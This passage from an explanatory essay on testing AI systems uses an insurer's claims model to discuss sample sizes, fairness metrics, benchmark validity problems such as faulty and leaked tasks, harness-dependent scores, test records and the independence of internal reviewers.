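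A high average can also hide inconsistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in 136 families of four similar versions, and each model answered every question six times. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their calculated chance of getting a whole family right, with four runs of each version, averaged 85.8%.

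Under this measure, occasional errors lower a score sharply. If a model answers a question correctly in five of its six runs, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain no error, so the question scores one third. A family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so small differences between models grow quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

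About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time. A tester who ran each question once would count both kinds of failure but could not tell them apart. A tester who ran a few questions many times would probably miss most of the first kind. Kelly and colleagues correctly accounted for the similarity between versions by resampling whole families to calculate their confidence intervals, so four versions of a question did not count as four unrelated questions. For the best twelve models, the correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20. By the formula above, the 544 questions gave about as much information as 340 to 430 unrelated ones.

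The researchers kept only questions that at least one of an earlier group of models had failed, so the results do not show how often these models fail in ordinary use. People also make mistakes on such questions. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original versions correctly, and nobody tested whether they could repeatedly answer all four versions correctly.

Which figure matters depends on the claim being made about the system. The insurer normally decides each customer's claim once, so the single-try error rate determines how many customers it wrongly rejects. Consistency matters if the insurer says it treats identical claims identically, or if one decision depends on several steps. If a system had to read ten documents correctly to decide a claim, and read each with 97.8% accuracy, it would get all ten right only about 80% of the time, assuming independent errors.

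### Measuring the property in the claim

The insurer also has to choose what to measure. Suppose that 2,250 of the year's 40,000 claims are invalid, and that the system recommends rejecting 1,800 of them along with 200 valid ones. If it recommends approving the rest, its accuracy is 98.4%, even though it misses 450 invalid claims, a fifth of all the invalid ones. Accuracy is high mainly because most claims are valid, and a system that approved everything would be 94.4% accurate. Testers call the share of recommended rejections that are correct *precision* (here 90%) and the share of invalid claims that the system catches *recall* (here 80%).

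Fairness has even more measures, and they can disagree. The International Actuarial Association says, for example, that a model that consistently approves fewer claims from older adults may indicate an age bias. One measure it suggests is the disparate impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by another's. If the insurer's system approves 72% of older customers' claims and 90% of younger customers' claims, the ratio is 0.80. A long-standing rule of thumb in US employment testing is that a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign.

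The ratio is uncertain too. With 100 claims in each group, the standard error of its natural logarithm is

√[(0.28 ÷ 72) + (0.10 ÷ 90)] ≈ 0.071,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.70 to 0.92. The system might be treating the groups much less equally than the headline figure suggests, or nearly equally. With 1,000 claims in each group the interval narrows to about 0.77 to 0.84, and the insurer still can't tell which side of 0.80 the true ratio is on. If it compares many pairs of groups, it should also expect some alarming ratios by chance.

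A more basic problem is that the ratio doesn't reflect which claims deserved approval. Here is one way the same approval rates could arise.

| | Older customers | Younger customers |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims approved | 720 of 750 (96%) | 864 of 900 (96%) |
| Invalid claims approved | 0 of 250 (0%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |
| All claims approved | 720 of 1,000 (72%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

Customers with valid claims have the same chance of approval whatever their age. The Association calls the gap in this chance between age groups the equal opportunity difference, and here it is zero. But the system approves invalid claims from younger customers far more often than those from older customers.

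A third measure, equalized odds, should catch this. It usually requires two groups to have the same true positive rate (the share of valid claims approved) and the same false positive rate (the share of invalid claims approved). The International Actuarial Association defines it by true positives and false negatives, which are valid claims that the system turns down. Every valid claim is either approved or turned down, so those two rates add up to 100%, and if one is equal across groups, the other is too. The Association's version of equalized odds is therefore equivalent to equal opportunity, and the system in the table would pass both. This looks like a mistake, because the same section recommends comparing false positive rates. But an actuary who copied the definition into a test plan would miss the 36 invalid claims.

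The Association's section on explainability has a similar problem. Explainability concerns whether people can understand why a model gave a particular output, but one of the measures the paper suggests for it is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen member of one class higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. If the insurer's model scores claims for signs of fraud, an AUC of 1 means that every fraudulent claim scores higher than every honest one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The paper correctly describes this as discriminative power, but it does not help a customer or a claims handler understand a decision. Even a neural network that nobody can interpret may have an excellent AUC.

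AUC does not show how many honest claims the insurer would hold back, because that depends on the cut-off score. The paper's other suggestions for explainability are more relevant, such as Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. The paper also points out that a good explanation for a customer differs from one for a modeller, so an insurer that promises customers understandable decisions should test whether customers understand them.

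These errors are easy to correct, but they show why a standard needs more than a list of respectable metrics. It should state which property each metric is evidence for and define the metric precisely enough that two testers would calculate the same number.

### Validity, and two benchmarks that lost it

People who design examinations have thought about this problem for much longer than AI developers. Their main American reference is the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing*, which three organizations have published together since 1966: the National Council on Measurement in Education, the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the American Psychological Association. It is guidance, not enforceable regulation, but the field widely treats it as a benchmark. The three organizations are now revising the current edition, published in 2014.

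The central concern in educational and psychological testing is validity. Melconian (2026), the head of an assessment technology company, summarises this in *AI and the Future of Testing Standards* as whether there is good evidence for what people take a score to mean and for the decisions they base on it. On this view, a score is valid for a particular use. A written driving exam can be good evidence that someone knows the rules of the road but poor evidence that they can park. The 2014 edition of the testing standards has a new chapter on fairness, which includes identifying and removing irrelevant influences on performance, according to AERA's briefing slides, *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*. For example, an arithmetic test in difficult English partly measures reading.

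The main threat to the validity of the insurer's test is its answer key. If the insurer used past decisions as the correct answers, a model that copied past handlers' unfair decisions would score well, so the test's scope requires two experienced handlers to decide each claim afresh. But if those two disagree on 5% of the claims, the answer key is too unreliable to test whether the model stays within a limit of one error in 1,000. The insurer would first have to resolve the disagreements, perhaps by clarifying what the policy covers.

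The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks AI evaluators to define what they want to measure, justify their tasks and metrics against that definition, and acknowledge what they left out. It warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score, and recommends checking automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample. It also notes that the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to show external validity, meaning that their results hold in real conditions.

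SWE-bench Verified, a prominent benchmark, failed on these grounds. Developers used its 500 real programming problems to compare AI models. A model had to fix a fault in existing software, and automated tests then checked the fix. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and removing the unsuitable ones. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. It explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

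One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently over 64 runs, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the problem description did not mention. One accepted a solution only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", although a programmer could have fixed the bug without it. Other tests checked for features that nobody had requested.

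Leakage was another problem. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or specific details of the task's wording, for at least some tasks, evidently because the models had seen them during training. One of OpenAI's own models solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

A larger sample would not have fixed the faulty tests or the leaked answers, and a confidence interval does not account for them. It measures only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of cases. With 500 problems and the top score of 80.9%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. But the audit found roughly 82 faulty problems among the 138 it examined, which is more than 16% of the whole benchmark, and it did not examine the other 362. A model that could solve every fair problem might therefore score less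 than 84%, while a weaker model that had memorized the answers might score more.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and leading models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of that benchmark, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, as in the earlier benchmark, and others were so lax that they could pass an incomplete fix. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The original checks missed the faults in both benchmarks, which suggests that testers should examine their own test cases about as carefully as the system they are testing, especially the cases it fails.

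### Techniques and coverage

Software testers often judge whether they have tested enough by coverage, the share of a program that their tests have exercised. In ordinary software, they might count the lines of code that ran. A neural network doesn't have separate lines of code for each situation, so researchers have proposed counting its neurons, the small calculations within the network. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues describe three such measures. Neuron coverage is the proportion of neurons whose output exceeded a chosen level during testing. A finer version divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many sections the tests reached. The third counts the neurons whose output fell outside its range in training.

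These measures can reveal parts of a model that the tests never used. But the syllabus says that high coverage does not guarantee that a model will cope with new situations, since a network can reach a correct answer for the wrong reason. It also notes that few commercial tools support these measures. It would be more useful for the insurer to check that its tests cover the range of claims it handles: flood, fire and theft, large and small amounts, clear and poor scans, and each important group of customers. To claim that fewer than 2% of recommended rejections in every group are wrongful, it needs to check about 149 from each group and find none wrongful.

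Other techniques in the syllabus help when nobody knows the correct answer. In metamorphic testing, a tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect. For example, a model that predicts age at death should give a lower figure if the person smokes more cigarettes. The insurer could add a genuine receipt that supports a claim and check that the recommendation does not change from "pay" to "reject". Such tests reveal contradictions but can miss a system that is consistently wrong. The original and altered claims are closely related, so the insurer shouldn't count them as two independent cases.

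Adversarial testing looks for small changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that make a model give the wrong answer. Back-to-back testing compares one system with another, such as an earlier version. The syllabus also teaches testers to check whether test data resemble the data the system will receive in use, and to have several people label the same examples and measure how often they agree.

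"Disparate impact" can refer to different tests for bias, so two testers could both truthfully report that they had tested for it and reach opposite conclusions. In Dussa-Zieger and colleagues' disparate impact analysis, testers change a sensitive characteristic in an application, such as the applicant's gender, and see whether the output changes. The actuaries' disparate impact ratio is a different method. If the insurer withholds age from its model, changing a customer's age cannot affect the result, so the system will pass Dussa-Zieger and colleagues' test. It could still disadvantage older customers through their postcodes, which a comparison of outcomes between groups would be more likely to reveal.

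### A fixed minimum or professional judgement?

A standard could require a fixed minimum number of test cases. Anyone could check whether a tester had complied, and a team under pressure to release a product could not decide for itself that 50 cases were enough. A minimum would also help junior testers argue with impatient managers.

No single number suits every claim. A minimum of 300 cases would be wasteful for a tool that suggests subject lines for internal emails and too few for a system that makes a harmful error once in 1,000 uses. Whether 149 cases are enough for the insurer depends on where they come from. A fixed number also gives testers a reason to pad the count with repeated runs, copied claims or questions that the model has already seen. Some teams cannot reach it. The International Actuarial Association mentions a relatively new life insurance product, for which relevant data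 are scarce. Setting a number now could also fix the wrong rules in place because, according to NIST, consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

Professional judgement can deal with all of these situations, and actuaries and statisticians have plenty of experience exercising it. But an outsider cannot easily tell good judgement from a decision made for convenience. If a standard requires only "sufficient" testing, almost any amount is defensible, and a disciplinary body would struggle to show that a member had fallen short.

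A standard that requires testers to justify their sample size would be better than one that fixes the number. Testers would record the claim, the highest error rate they could accept, the confidence level, the population from which they drew the cases, and the resulting sample size. They would still use judgement, but another competent person could check their arithmetic and challenge their choices. Fixed minimums would still make sense for narrow uses where a regulator can say how much harm is tolerable, as in the syllabus's example of 299 cases without an error for a safety-critical system.

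A team that cannot reach the required number should make a weaker claim. Suppose the insurer's handlers have time to reassess only 60 recommended rejections and find none of the final decisions wrong. The 95% upper limit is then about 5% of recommended rejections, or nearly 100 wrongful rejections a year, when the target allows at most 40. The insurer cannot yet say that the system meets its target. It could postpone the release, or have a second handler review every rejection while it collects more cases.

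## What should the record of a test contain?

A test record should let a competent outsider see what the testers did, judge whether it supports their claim and, where possible, repeat it. The outsider might be a new employee, a regulator, or an expert witness in a customer's lawsuit. By the time they read it, the people who ran the test may have left, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. If the insurer made a weaker claim because it could check only 60 cases, the record should include that number.

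### Who should be able to follow the record

Under both actuarial and auditing standards, records should be clear to a qualified professional who did not do the work. Section 3.7 of the Actuarial Standards Board's modelling standard says documentation should allow "another actuary qualified in the same practice area" to assess whether the work was reasonable. In countries that have adopted International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 230, the audit file must allow an experienced auditor with no previous connection with the audit to understand the procedures, the evidence and results, and the important conclusions and judgements.

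The auditors' standard, ISA 230, is stricter about who the reader is. Its "experienced auditor" may work for the same firm but cannot have worked on the same audit, whereas "another actuary" could be a colleague who remembers why the team left out flood claims and doesn't notice that the reason is missing from the file. ISA 230 also treats spoken explanations as inadequate support on their own, although an auditor may use them to clarify what is in the file.

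The two clauses differ even more in how binding they are. Under the American clause, an actuary only "should consider" preparing and keeping documentation, and the rule about the other actuary applies only to those who decide to prepare it. An actuary who considers keeping a record and decides against it still complies with section 3.7. That actuary would be in a weak position if a client complained, and other standards may require some of the material, but the clause itself requires too little for AI testing.

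ISA 230 requires auditors to record the particular items they tested, who did the work and when, and who reviewed it. They ordinarily have 60 days after the date of their report to assemble the final file. After that, they must keep everything in it for the retention period, which is ordinarily at least five years, and anyone who adds to the file must note the date and the reason.

British actuaries must also document their work. The Financial Reporting Council's *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2025) explains how to apply its general standard, TAS 100, whose principles are mandatory. Principle 6 requires documentation with enough detail for technically competent reviewers to understand the matters involved and assess the judgements.

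These rules were made for readers who want to understand and judge somebody's work, and they don't require that the reader be able to repeat it. For an AI system, repeating the test may be the only way to find out what produced the result. The reader also needs more than one kind of expertise. An actuary who knows home insurance could judge the insurer's sample of claims but might not realise that a setting had made the model ignore half of each file.

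### One model, four scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions or a stated goal. An AI model has to work out each game by playing it, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. By the end of July 2026, a reader could find at least four scores for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Score | Games | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | Semi-private | Standard |
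| 13.3% | Public | Standard |
| 38.3% | Public | OpenAI's own, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories |
| 95.35% | Public | Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program; weak games played again |

The first two scores differ because they come from different games. The other differences come mainly from the harness, the software that surrounds a model and controls what it can see, remember and use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings but not the model.

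The highest score comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They ran the model at its second-highest effort setting, then used the highest setting to replay every game that had scored below 80, and kept the better result for each. They published this rule, so readers can allow for it. Otherwise, readers would probably assume that the model had played each game once.

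The problem persisted with better models. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported that it scored 70.3% in the standard set-up. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% in the equivalent adapted set-up and 49.8% in the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard set-up. The headline of TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) gave only the 100% score.

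Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the standard set-up shows how models compare when they all have the same minimal interface, while the adapted one shows how well a model performs with the memory features its provider designed for it. The foundation now publishes both scores and labels them.

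The record should also describe the test set-up, because the model's name and effort setting are not enough to interpret a score. In September, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard set-up, depending on how much effort the testers allowed. In the adapted set-up, it scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", and its best score was 99.9%. Many people mistakenly compared that 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up. The technology news site TNW made the same mistake and corrected it in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

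The insurer could easily make a similar mistake. Suppose its testers give the model each complete claim file, but the live system drops the oldest pages when a file is long. The customer's original report of the damage might be on those pages. The testers would be measuring a better system than the one that decides claims, and nobody could tell from a record that named only the model.

### What to write down, and why

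The record should start with the purpose of the test and the exact system tested: the version of each component, the effort setting and any setting that controls randomness. Testers should attach the prompts (the written instructions to the model), because a summary is not enough to rerun the test. They should also list the tools the model could use and what it could remember between steps. For example, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it write and run its own code, and cautions that those results reflect the model and its tools together.

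The record should also describe the test data, including where the cases came from, how the testers chose them, and which ones the developers had already used to build or adjust the system. It should include dates, because right answers can change. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, gives the example of a question about who is prime minister. For the insurer, a change in policy wording could turn a correct rejection into a wrong one.

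Grading is part of the test, so the record should include any instructions given to human graders and the version and prompt of any AI model used as a grader. The Canadian institute also wants evaluators to disclose how much humans checked the automatic grades, since an AI grader can repeat the same kind of mistake and push the score in one direction.

The record should also give the number of attempts and all the results. If a system gets each case right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a team that reruns the failures once and keeps the better answer will report about 99%. Leaving out whole runs is just as misleading. A system with the careless handlers from the earlier example had about a 22% chance of handling 300 claims without a wrongful rejection. If the team tried three separate samples of 300 and filed only the best one, the chance of filing a sample with no wrongful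 rejections would rise to about 53%. Teams abandon some runs for innocent reasons, such as a server failure, but a reader can judge the reason only if the run is in the record.

Results for each case are more useful than totals. The Canadian institute points out that a score of 83 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 89%, so a rival's 87 may not be a real improvement. But when both systems have taken the same test, overlapping intervals aren't enough to decide whether one is better. Suppose one system scores 83 and another 91, whose intervals also overlap. If the second got every question right that the first did, plus eight more, a difference that one-sided would arise by chance less than 1% of the time between equally good systems. If it gained 13 questions and lost 5, a difference at least that one-sided would arise about 10% of the time. The totals are the same in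 both cases, so a reader needs the individual results to tell which occurred.

The record should also list departures from the plan, with reasons, and the limitations of the result. The Canadian institute includes conflicts of interest in its minimum contents, so that readers know how the evaluator is connected to the developer. A named person should sign and date the decision the organisation based on the test.

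The record should also include a dated note explaining each later correction, so that readers don't have to guess why a figure changed. According to TNW, the magazine *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the company had changed five figures. The model's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A draft sent to journalists gave its ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the live post gave 99.99%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% for maximum effort and 99.9% for high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched from one setting to the other.

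Not all the changes favoured OpenAI, and the company told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, said scores often shift in the hours before a launch and suggested that companies explain what changed when they revise a score. This would take very little effort. Two Stanford researchers found a more basic omission in OpenAI's published documentation, which did not give the number of items in the hallucination test. Readers need that number to calculate a confidence interval.

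### What the actuaries' guidance covers

The International Actuarial Association's *Documentation of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) is a companion to its testing paper and, like that paper, includes a disclaimer that it sets no requirements. It suggests two structured summaries. A data card describes a dataset, including its sources, the period it covers, its known gaps and who is responsible for it. A model card describes a model's purpose, capabilities and limitations.

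Much of the paper's advice would help the competent stranger. It recommends that actuaries document how they divided the data between training and testing, how they calculated each metric, and why they chose it. They should keep a change log that names who made each change and who authorised it. They should also record whether anyone independent validated the model, and the outcome. This field is useful even when nobody did, because the team has to write "none" where a reader will see it. The paper also recommends a documented sign-off before every deployment, update or fix.

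Representative test cases, with their inputs and outputs, come at the end, in a list of disclosures that "could become necessary, depending on the model". They should be more prominent, because a claims expert could learn more about the insurer's system from ten real examples of claims and recommendations than from several pages about its architecture.

The main weakness of the Association's paper is that it describes how to document a model and treats the test as one part of the model's history. It does not mention recording the number of attempts, so an actuary could follow all of its advice and still report only the best of three runs. It also does not mention abandoned runs, departures from the test plan, the prompts given to a language model, or how long to keep the record.

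### The insurer's record, written badly and then well

Here is how the insurer's team might record its test of wrongful rejections.

> *March. Tested the new claims AI on several hundred old claims. Accuracy was over 90%, which meets the target. There were a few teething problems, now fixed. Handlers caught nearly all the mistakes. Happy to go live. Claims technology team.*

Even if every sentence is true, a stranger cannot tell which version the team tested, what the 90% measures, or how many mistakes the handlers missed. If the team fixed the problems after the test, the insurer is about to release a system that nobody has tested. No individual has taken responsibility for the decision.

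Here is a better record of the same test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Release 4.1 meets the limits for wrongful rejection in the scope statement. The plan allowed at most 3 wrongful rejections in 400 cases. |
| System | Release 4.1, frozen on 1 March, with the supplier's model at "medium" effort. Prompts, cut-off scores and component versions attached. The model sees the whole claim file, as in live use. |
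| Tools and environment | Read-only access to the policy database. On 5 March the test lead tried to send a letter and a payment from the copied system, and neither left the company. |
| Data | 400 claims drawn at random from the 1,930 claims closed in 2025 that Release 4.1 recommended rejecting. The developers had used no 2025 claims to build or adjust the system. Also 100 recommended rejections known to be wrong, mixed into the handlers' queue. |
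| Graders | Two experienced handlers decided each of the 400 claims without seeing the recommendation. A third settled disagreements. |
| Attempts | One run per claim. A separate check ran 50 of the claims five times each, and 48 received the same recommendation every time. |
| Abandoned run | Stopped on 9 March after 62 claims, because the cut-off scores came from Release 4.0. Seven of the 62 recommended rejections were wrong. Results kept but not counted. |
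| Results | 372 of the 400 recommended rejections were correct (93%, with a 95% interval of 90.1% to 95.1%). Handlers overturned 26 of the other 28, leaving 2 wrongful rejections. They also overturned 88 of the 100 known errors. Results for each case attached. |
| Deviations | Nine handlers took part instead of twelve, because of a storm. The head of risk approved this on 12 March, before seeing any results. |
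| Limitations | The two graders disagreed on 5 claims, all about gradual damage. The third found all 5 rejections correct. If all 5 were wrong, there would be 7 wrongful rejections and the system would fail. |
| Independence | No independent validation. The test lead works in claims technology and has no bonus that depends on the release. |
| Sign-off | Head of risk, 28 March. Approved, provided that a specialist decides every claim about gradual damage. |

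A reader can calculate from the 2 wrongful rejections in 400 that the true rate is probably below 1.6% of recommended rejections (the 95% upper limit), or about 31 a year, which is under the insurer's limit of 2%, or 40 a year. The record also shows that this reassuring result depends on one person's opinion of five claims. The team could easily have left out this dependence, and including it led to a sensible condition on the release.

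A template makes such omissions harder because an empty box is easy to see. The Canadian institute expects evaluators to use report templates more often and points to one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. It also warns that rigid formats can encourage gaming. The first version of the insurer's record, for example, would easily have filled a box for "accuracy". The template should fix the questions but let testers choose the measures that suit their claim.

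The Canadian article belongs to a series by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network's separate best-practice document covers how to track results and what logs to keep. These documents are all guidance.

### Who should see what

The complete record is for the organisation that relies on the test, and other readers may need less. The Canadian institute starts from a presumption of openness and distinguishes what evaluators should share with the public, with trusted bodies such as governments, and with the system's developers or owners.

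If the insurer hires an outside firm to run its test, the firm should give the insurer the full record, including failures and abandoned runs. The insurer's regulator should be able to see the same record in confidence. Customers need a short public summary, which would not help anyone commit fraud. It should state what the system does, the version tested, the number of cases used, the results with their uncertainty, the main limitations, and who did the testing.

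Security is one good reason to withhold some details from the public. If testers find that a particular change to a repair bill always fools the document reader, the insurer should fix the fault before describing it publicly. For more dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, the Canadian institute recommends describing how evaluators built and checked the test questions, perhaps with invented examples, and sharing the real questions only with vetted people who need them.

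Privacy is another reason to keep claim files out of the record, since they can contain bank details, medical information and photographs of people's homes. The record can refer to each claim by number while the documents stay in the claims archive, where access is already restricted. But data protection law may eventually require the insurer to delete those documents, after which nobody can repeat the test exactly. The insurer should note the deletion date and keep whatever results it lawfully can.

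Test items may also need to stay secret, because public ones can leak into training data, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports top scores only on unpublished sets of tasks. In July 2026, NIST launched a testing programme with datasets that model developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The Canadian institute thinks evaluators would need to withhold a large proportion of their questions, because developers can use published ones to generate similar questions for training.

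The same problem can arise between a tester and a supplier. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both evaluators and model owners need to keep some information private, and that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. If the insurer sends all 400 test claims to its model supplier to explain a fault, it may not be able to rely on those claims in its next test. It could instead send five examples and leave them out of future tests.

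When a test set is secret, outsiders cannot find faults in its questions. Reviewers found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified by examining them one by one. Anyone who keeps a test set secret should therefore let someone trustworthy inspect it and should publish how they made and checked it.

The public version should always state what kind of information is missing and why. The Canadian institute's reasons for withholding information are misuse, safety and the validity of the test. Avoiding embarrassment is not one of them, and an insurer that withheld its error rate as "security-sensitive" would be misusing the exception.

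### Is this too much paperwork?

A small team may reasonably object that a full record will take longer to write than the test takes to run. This objection is right for some tools. Software that suggests subject lines for internal emails, for example, doesn't need a twelve-row table.

The usual answer is that the record should be proportionate. The Financial Reporting Council's guidance of October 2025 suggests that actuaries consider how much judgement the work involves, how complex it is, what the user could lose by relying on it, and how much the user already knows. The guidance describes itself as "persuasive not prescriptive", but it helps actuaries decide how to meet mandatory requirements.

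In one of its scenarios, an actuary at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has to price an unusual risk for a negotiation the next day. The actuary fills in a template that already lists common risks, types of data, checks and models, and adds the judgements particular to this job. A second template reuses those answers and adds the detail a colleague needs to review the work. The actuary meets the documentation requirements without missing the deadline.

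In another scenario, an actuary recommends thousands of small changes to the bonuses on life insurance policies. Many make no material difference to the company's finances but could matter to individual policyholders, so the actuary still has to give the board enough information about them. Similarly, 40 wrongful rejections a year might not be noticeable in the insurer's accounts, but each could be serious for the customer. The insurer should therefore consider the harm to customers as well as the cost to itself when deciding how much to record.

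The guidance allows actuaries to consider who, if anyone, will review the work when deciding how much detail to include. This is a weakness because an actuary who expects no review might write very little, and then have little to show if a customer complained two years later. It would be safer to assume that someone unfamiliar with the work will eventually read the record of any test that affects customers.

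When time is short, the team should first save whatever it cannot reconstruct later: the version, the settings, the prompts, the cases and every result. Software can log most of this automatically. Explanations can be brief, and the team can expand them if somebody asks. The French AI institute's article in the network's series recommends starting with light tests when resources are limited. UK AISI notes that even then, evaluators should make the limitations clear. For the subject-line tool, the whole record might be an automatic log and two sentences: "Two of us tried it on 50 old emails and found nothing offensive or badly misleading. We did not test it in any language other than English."

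## When is review by a colleague independent enough?

The insurer's test record includes the entry "No independent validation". Most organisations that want to fill that gap ask a colleague, who is available, knows the business and may already have access to confidential files. Suppose the insurer's head of risk wants somebody to examine the tests of Release 4.2 before it goes live. The candidates are another engineer in claims technology, a statistician from the pricing department, and a small validation unit in the risk department. All are colleagues, but they would face very different pressures to approve the release.

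### Pressures on an internal reviewer

The engineer may have helped design the tests. People who review their own work tend to repeat the reasoning that led to the original mistake. An engineer who assumed during development that the model reads the whole claim file will probably not think to check whether it does.

Pay can compromise a reviewer's independence even if the reviewer did none of the work. If everyone in claims technology gets a bonus when Release 4.2 launches by 30 June, a reviewer from that department stands to lose the bonus by reporting a serious fault on 25 June. The reviewer could help the launch along by accepting a weak explanation or rating a serious finding as minor, without falsifying anything.

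The statistician has no share in that bonus but may still defer to senior people. If the executive sponsoring the release also sits on the promotions committee, a junior statistician has good reason to phrase a serious objection as a question. Colleagues who have worked together for years may also challenge each other less, because they tend to trust each other's explanations.

### What protects a reviewer

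The usual safeguard is a separate reporting line, so that nobody responsible for the product decides the reviewer's pay or promotion. An organisation can check this by tracing both reporting lines upwards until they meet. If the validation unit and claims technology both report to an operations director whose main target is the launch date, the separation is weaker than it looks on the organisation chart.

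Reviewers also need the power to delay a release, or their findings are only advice. The insurer could require the reviewer's signature before launch and allow only the chief executive to overrule a refusal, in writing, with a copy to the board. The company could still launch without the signature, but the chief executive would have to take responsibility.

Developers should respond to each finding in writing, stating what they will do and by when, and the reviewer should decide whether they have done it. Otherwise, a developer can mark a finding as "resolved" when somebody has only promised to look into it.

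Rotating reviewers helps because they can become less independent over time. A reviewer who approved the last four releases may be reluctant to report a fault that was present in all of them. However, a new reviewer knows less about the system, so the insurer might use two reviewers and replace one each year.

A company with twelve employees cannot do all of this, but it can still make sure that the reviewer did not build the system, has no bonus that depends on the launch, and can raise objections directly with the owner.

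### Effective challenge in American banks

American bank regulators have developed these ideas further than most. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had relied on models that underestimated how many investments could lose value together. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* attributes part of the damage to a lack of independent challenge to those models.

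SR 11-7 was built around effective challenge. In its covering letter, the Federal Reserve described this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Effective challenge depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence", and each of the insurer's candidates could lack one of these. The engineer understands the system but has poor incentives. The statistician has better incentives but may not have learned much about language models from pricing work. The validation unit may have the right incentives and skills but no influence, if claims technology can launch the system without waiting for its report.

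Under the 2011 guidance, validators were generally supposed to be people who had not developed the model, did not use it, and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically. The regulators told banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes, and did not treat separate reporting lines as proof of it.

SR 11-7 had practical force because examiners could criticise a bank that ignored it. In *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, concluded that the guidance was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. This did not make following it a legal duty for banks, because the Act defines "rule" broadly and concerns Congress's power to review what agencies issue. The opinion article reads too much into the decision when it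 takes it to mean that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory expectation whatever its label.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

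The agencies kept the principle of effective challenge, which requires challengers to have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. But they now state that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how a bank organises its risk management. They say banks should define clear responsibilities for handling conflicts of interest between development and validation groups, but they don't ask for any particular separation between the two.

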